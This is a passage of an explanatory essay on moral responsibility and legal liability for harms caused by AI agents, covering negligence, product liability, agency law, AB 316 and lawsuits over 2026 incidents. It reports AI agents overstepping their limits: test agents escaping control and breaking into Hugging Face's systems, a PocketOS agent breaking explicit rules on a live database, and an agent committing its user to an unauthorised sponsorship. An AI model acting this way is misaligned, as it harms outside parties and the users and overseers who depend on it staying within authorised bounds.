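Distinguishing the four problems is more useful than arguing over whether there is a gap, because they need different remedies. If the retailer keeps no records, it cannot explain the order for 400 cases to its own accountants. Better records would solve that, but they would have done little for OpenAI in June 2026, when staff understood the alert fairly well and let the test continue. That was closer to a failure of active responsibility, which a rule requiring staff to pause the test would address better.

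*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that even when nobody can rightly be blamed for a harm, this need not be a serious problem. Engineers can prevent a repeat by correcting the software, and people can honour the dead by holding a funeral rather than punishing someone. But the correction comes too late for the first victim, and the prospect of blame might have led someone to make it sooner. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that much of the disagreement continues an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment matter, so facts about AI alone will probably not settle it.

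### When blame spreads too thin or lands on the nearest person

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain.

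The chapter distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out their shares. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat many hands as one source of the gap. Both can be right, depending on the case. The ferry's crew failed in recognisable duties. But if 20 people each make a reasonable decision and the combination is dangerous, the only individual at fault may be whoever should have checked the combination. If the organisation never gave anyone that job, its leaders are to blame for the omission.

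Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues note that only she carried criminal liability, although investigators had documented engineering failures at Uber. She had certainly been negligent, they say, but it was unfair for her to take all the blame.

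Requiring a human to approve an agent's actions can easily create a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An employee who has to approve 200 orders an hour has 18 seconds for each. If one turns out badly, the record will show that the employee approved it, but not how little time they had to check it. Porter and colleagues propose that the duties of such a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the available support, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a manager also measures how quickly the employee approves orders, the employee's duties conflict, and they probably aren't achievable either.

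### Who owes what for the 400 cases

Suppose a software company developed the purchasing agent, the retailer deployed it, and an employee was watching its activity on the day of the order. Each of the four parties in the table may owe something different.

| Party | Explanation owed | What would justify blame | Reasonable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | How it tested the agent on order forms | Knowing that the agent confused units with cases and not warning the retailer | Correct the fault and warn other customers |
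| Retailer | Why the agent could place such a large order alone | Leaving out a cheap check against an obvious kind of error | Bear most of the loss and add the check |
| Supplier | When and how it changed the page | Making the change easy to miss, or noticing a likely mistake and shipping anyway | Label the form clearly and perhaps take back unopened cases |
| Employee on duty | What they saw and did | Ignoring a clear warning that they had the time and authority to act on | Report the order promptly |

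Matthias would probably say that nobody is responsible for the entry of 400, although the retailer may be responsible for using the agent at all. Porter's theory of delegation suggests that the retailer and the software company are responsible. Kiener would add the supplier if it had a duty to make its form clear, and the employee only if the job included guarding against bad orders and the employee's conduct contributed to this one.

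On the facts given, the retailer deserves the most blame. It could have foreseen that the agent might order the wrong quantity and easily prevented it, but it relied on a spending cap more than twelve times the size of a normal order. The blame is mild because the retailer mostly harmed itself. It would deserve more blame if the agent had been spending a customer's money.

The software company's responsibility depends on what it knew, and the supplier's depends on how clearly the word "case" appeared on the page. If it was in large type, the supplier owes little more than an honest answer, though a decent supplier might still accept returns.

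The employee is the easiest person to blame but may not be at fault. The agent had permission to order without approval, so the employee may not have known about the order until the boxes arrived. If the screen had warned that the order was twelve times the usual size, and the employee had an hour to cancel it, some blame would be fair. The retailer would still be at fault for relying on one person to catch the error.

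Much of this would change if a second order for 400 cases went through, because the retailer could no longer call a mix-up between units and cases unforeseen.

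## Legal liability

To recover the cost of its surplus stock, the retailer needs a legal claim against a particular party and evidence for every element of that claim. There are three main routes to a claim over an agent's act.

| Route | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm |
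| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers |
| Contract and agency | The agent's act counts as the act of the party using it, and that party owes something as a result |

The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state. None of these routes lets anyone sue the agent itself, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with.

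### Negligence

A defendant breaches its duty of care if it does less than a reasonable person would in its position. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L.

Suppose the retailer's agent also buys stock for a client and places 52 orders a year. If one order in 1,000 goes as badly as the order for 400 cases, and each such failure costs the client $20,000 after resale, the expected loss is $1,040 a year. Holding unusually large orders for approval might cost $200 a year in staff time, so it would be negligent not to do it. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and for most agents nobody has a good estimate of the probability of failure. Law professor Ryan Calo adds in Axios' *Making companies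 liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes a breach harder to prove.

The claimant must also show that the loss probably would not have happened without the breach. This can be difficult if the agent's behaviour is partly random. Suppose an agent misreads a certain order form in 40% of runs, and its developer negligently left out a warning that would have cut this to 25%. If the warning never causes a misreading, it would have prevented 15 of every 40 misreadings, or 37.5%. A customer who suffered a misreading would probably have suffered it anyway, so the claim fails. If the warning would have cut the rate to 15%, it would have prevented 62.5% of misreadings, and the customer could recover the whole loss.

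In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares this problem to medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts award compensation for the lost chance. In the first version of the example, this would be 37.5% of the loss. Rerunning the agent many times could provide the rates needed for this calculation, but the claimant would need access to the agent and a realistic copy of its environment.

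### The kind of harm or its exact course

Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

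This rule leaves room for argument about what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated an eruption caused by an unknown chemical reaction as a different kind of accident. The worker lost. Both victims suffered burns from an obvious source of heat, so the different results depend largely on how the judges described the accidents.

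Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how broadly it is described. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Claimants will want a broad description, because it is easy to foresee that an agent with control of a stove might turn it on at a dangerous time. Developers will want a narrow one, because the particular chain of inputs and outputs that led the agent to do so is probably impossible to foresee.

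Abungu, a researcher affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, finds that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause (whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach). Duty matters most for Abungu's proposal because judges usually decide it, and if they find the harm unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury considers what the developer did. Abungu wants courts to accept as a general rule that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so developers would not have to pay for every injury.

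Abungu argues that developers choose performance over predictability, and so should not benefit when their systems behave unpredictably. This is only partly convincing, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable language model whose every decision is easy to predict. But developers do choose whether to connect such a model to a stove and whether to limit when it can switch the stove on, and those choices are enough to support a duty of care.

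The proposal covers only personal injury. Many of the losses that software agents cause are purely financial, and courts in common-law countries usually reject negligence claims for such losses, especially between parties who could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Exceptions include claims over careless professional advice.

### Product liability

In the United States, claimants usually rely on one of three kinds of defect:

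- **Manufacturing defect.** The product departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it.
- **Design defect.** The design itself is unreasonably dangerous, which in many states means that a reasonable alternative would have been safer.
- **Warning defect.** The seller did not give adequate instructions or warn of a foreseeable risk.

A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the maker was careless. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make many claims easier. However, every copy of a model has the same flaw, as with a bad design, and Herbosch accepts that the traditional distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly. Failure-to-warn claims avoid that problem. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that if a deployer's agent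 entered someone else's systems, a claimant might argue that the vendor never warned the deployer of this risk.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's death.

European Union Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

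Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. But it cannot use that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. An agent's developer often keeps such control for years. The Directive's recitals say that if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product should count as newly placed on the market when the modification occurs.

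The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. A claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, especially because of technical complexity.
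2. The claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut the presumption. In the stove case, the resident would not have to explain why the model produced the command. Logs showing that the agent switched on the stove unprompted would be strong evidence of a likely defect, and the developer would then have to offer another explanation.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but PocketOS could not claim for its database. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific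 and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may, within limits, make them liable anyway. Developers will probably use that defence for new kinds of agent behaviour.

### Contract and agency

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another, called the principal. If the principal authorizes a buyer to order stock, the buyer's orders bind the principal. They may do so even when the buyer exceeds a private limit, if the principal's conduct led the seller to believe the buyer had authority.

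The law generally treats a software agent as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The retailer therefore cannot escape the order for 400 cases because no employee saw it. The Act's drafters noted in 1999 that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt.

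The tool theory is harder to apply when an agent does something its user clearly did not want. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

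If the agent was just a tool, its promise counts as Heyneman's. If courts instead apply the rules for human agents, they must ask whether he had authorised the sponsorship or led the other side to think he had. Letting an agent negotiate may suggest that it has authority to make small commitments, but perhaps not to spend $31,000. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 offers a compromise. Under one provision, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

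The law of mistake can produce a similar result. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore trading platform Quoine led a program run by its customer B2C2 to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal held that B2C2 could keep the benefit of its contracts. Because the programs had no knowledge, the judges considered what the programmer had known, and found that he had not known the other traders would be making a mistake. That test is harder to apply to a language-model agent than to a program with fixed rules, because the person who set up the agent may have had no view about any price it accepted.

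### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

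Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

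*Moffatt* has limited value as a precedent, although people often cite it as a ruling on AI agents. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and the tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract. The case was also easy to decide because Air Canada gave little evidence of how it had tried to make the chatbot accurate.

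In July 2024, a federal court in California issued a more important ruling for vendors in *Mobley v. Workday*. A job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him at many companies. The court allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The legal agent in this case is the vendor, not the software, so a company that supplies an AI system may be directly liable for a task its customers delegate to it. This ruling was also preliminary. It was made under anti-discrimination law and may not extend to an AI agent that buys stock.

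### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California has barred the kind of argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

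Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise any other defence, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. A developer cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent caused the harm, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument restores most of the protection that AB 316 removed if the court asks whether the exact course of events was foreseeable, but very little if the court asks only about the kind of harm.

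The law also leaves the claimant to prove every part of the case. If a claim requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, the claimant has to show that someone at the company knew. An AI agent's own "knowledge" probably doesn't count. The law often treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns at work, but a tool has no knowledge to pass on. What Anthropic's staff knew therefore matters more for such a claim than what Claude Mythos 5 represented about its surroundings.

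AB 316 does not specify how to divide liability either. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this is a problem when agents from several developers combine without direct human authorisation, and lists three possible rules: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The choice of rule determines who bears the risk that a developer cannot pay. Suppose a victim loses $90,000, three developers are 60%, 30% and 10% at fault, and the first is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $90,000 from either of the others. Under proportional fault, the victim can collect only those two developers' shares, which total $36,000.

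Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He wants to use the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices before considering new ones.

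Ferguson also said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That does not describe the main incidents of 2026 well, since nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the PocketOS agent broke explicit rules. But his legal position does not depend on that claim, because a company that gives an agent access to a live database can be responsible for the result whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

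Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would not hold developers liable for everything their agents do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that a company is not liable just because others could use its product to deceive. On the same day he supported action against DoNotPay for deceptive claims about its own AI. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become an all-purpose AI regulator, according to *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026).

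### The 400 cases in court

The order for 400 cases cost the retailer $44,000 more than it intended, although it can resell some of the stock. The table shows the weakest point of each possible claim. The software company is the developer, the retailer is the deployer and the employee on duty is the user.

| Claim | Negligence | Product liability | Contract and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer against the software company | The loss is purely financial | The loss is purely financial, and in the EU a business cannot claim | The licence probably limits liability |
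| Supplier against the retailer, if the retailer refuses to pay | The loss is purely financial | The retailer did not make the agent, and the loss is financial | Few weaknesses, unless the supplier knew of the mistake |
| Retailer against the employee | The employee may have had no chance to stop the order | The employee did not make or sell the agent | The order was the retailer's, not the employee's |
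| Retailer against the supplier | The loss is financial, and the page may have been clear | The goods were not defective | The retailer must show more than its own mistake |

The retailer's best chance against the software company is probably a claim under their contract. If the contract promises that the agent will enter quantities correctly, the retailer can claim for breach without proving carelessness. But software licences often disclaim such promises and cap damages, for example at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $500 a month, that cap would limit its recovery to $6,000. The software company would also argue that the retailer should have limited the quantity.

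The retailer could try to undo the purchase by arguing that it made a mistake. In most US states, a party can escape a contract because of its own serious mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The supplier had no record of earlier orders from this retailer, so it had little reason to find 400 cases odd. The retailer's argument is much stronger if the word "case" was in small print or other customers had already complained about the change.

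The employee faces little risk from any of these claims. Many legal systems make it difficult for an employer to recover losses from an employee for ordinary carelessness. An employee who ignored a clear warning is more likely to be disciplined than held liable.

The negligence analysis changes if somebody is hurt. Suppose staff stack the surplus in an aisle and it falls on a customer. The customer would have a strong claim against the retailer, because falling stock is an obvious danger and the injury is physical. A claim against the software company would be much weaker, because the staff's careless stacking caused the injury more directly than the agent's order did.

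### Claims after the 2026 intrusions

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. The nonprofit relies on AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted by themselves. It wants the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

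The word "knowingly" is probably LASST's biggest problem on the merits. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were scanning its internal network, but that does not show that anyone knew of an attack on Hugging Face in July. LASST could argue that continuing the test after such a warning was enough to meet that requirement. LASST may also have to defend its right to sue, because the computer crime law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data.

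Federal hacking law has a similar difficulty. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally (Zweifel-Keegan). Ohm agrees that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November with claims that avoid this problem. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and its testing environment.

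The state has evidence for that description. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If many of those episodes came before July, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. The parties may still dispute some facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own security tool led responders to the stolen credentials.

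The nuisance claim may be harder to win because it requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, but the direct victims were particular organisations. The deception claim depends on what people at OpenAI said and knew, so the agents' autonomy hardly matters.

Bonta is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, a small sum for a company of its size, but if the court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That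 may be relevant to what counts as reasonable care, though an entire industry can fall short of that standard.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that left their test environments. International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026) adds that the agency planned to demand testimony from top executives. Both lawsuits are at an early stage, so they show which legal theories claimants consider promising but not which ones courts will accept.

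### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch thinks existing tort law needs only targeted refinements, because AI agents largely resemble other products and courts have long dealt with complex machines and uncertain causes. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that similarly argues that autonomy by itself should not create a gap in responsibility. The rejection of Air Canada's argument and the passage of AB 316 support this position.

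Herbosch also warns that too much liability could discourage useful technology, because developers receive only part of its benefits. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $10 million, bring others $30 million in benefits and cause $15 million in harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million and so would not release the agent, even though society would gain $25 million overall. Reducing liability would solve this problem, but it would leave the people harmed by the agent to bear the losses while others benefited. A public subsidy would avoid that, though governments may find it harder to arrange.

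Yao accepts that a general kind of harm may be foreseeable, but doubts that this helps a court divide fault between a user and a developer. Yao proposes examining the interaction record to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised. If a person controls each step, ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, courts can draw on the rules on independent contractors. If the agent drifts from the task without checking, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic" (a departure from work for the employee's own purposes) and also looks to strict product liability.

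An employer is usually not liable for an employee's frolic, meaning conduct outside the job for the employee's own purposes, but the victim can still sue the employee. Software can't be sued, so treating an AI agent's deviation as a frolic would leave the victim without compensation unless liability passed to the developer. Yao's proposed standard of care for developers would require an agent to verify its constraints, disclose uncertainty, check in with the user and keep good logs. An agent that met this standard would have asked the retailer before spending twelve times the usual amount on 400 cases.

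The approach depends on complete, honestly kept records, which the defendant often controls. It is also less useful for the 2026 intrusions, because OpenAI and Anthropic built the models and ran or commissioned the tests themselves, so there was no ordinary customer to share the fault. The open question is what a developer owes to a stranger whose systems its agents enter.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A model developer often has no contract with the victim, and its contract with the deployer may cap what it owes. It can also blame the deployer's harness or permissions, and sometimes it is right. Victims can usually recover little for purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims. The EU's new Directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it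 is a company and OpenAI had not put its internal research model on the market.

Strict liability would close much of this gap by making developers pay for harm however careful they had been. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Legislatures could impose it, or could name a responsible party in advance. The policy group interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the car is autonomous enough.

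Neither the EU nor the United States has yet followed that example for agents in general. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence-type claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the recent incidents have renewed calls for such a law, including liability for harm during testing. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. However, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

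Both sides have a strong case, but for different kinds of harm. If an agent burns down a house, existing law gives the victim several plausible claims, and Abungu's proposed change would make one of them easier to bring. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test and causes only financial loss, the victim may have to prove an intention that nobody had, or claim for a loss that is usually not recoverable in negligence. A narrow law could deal with this by making developers pay the reasonable costs of anyone whose systems their agents enter without permission, whether or not anyone intended the entry.
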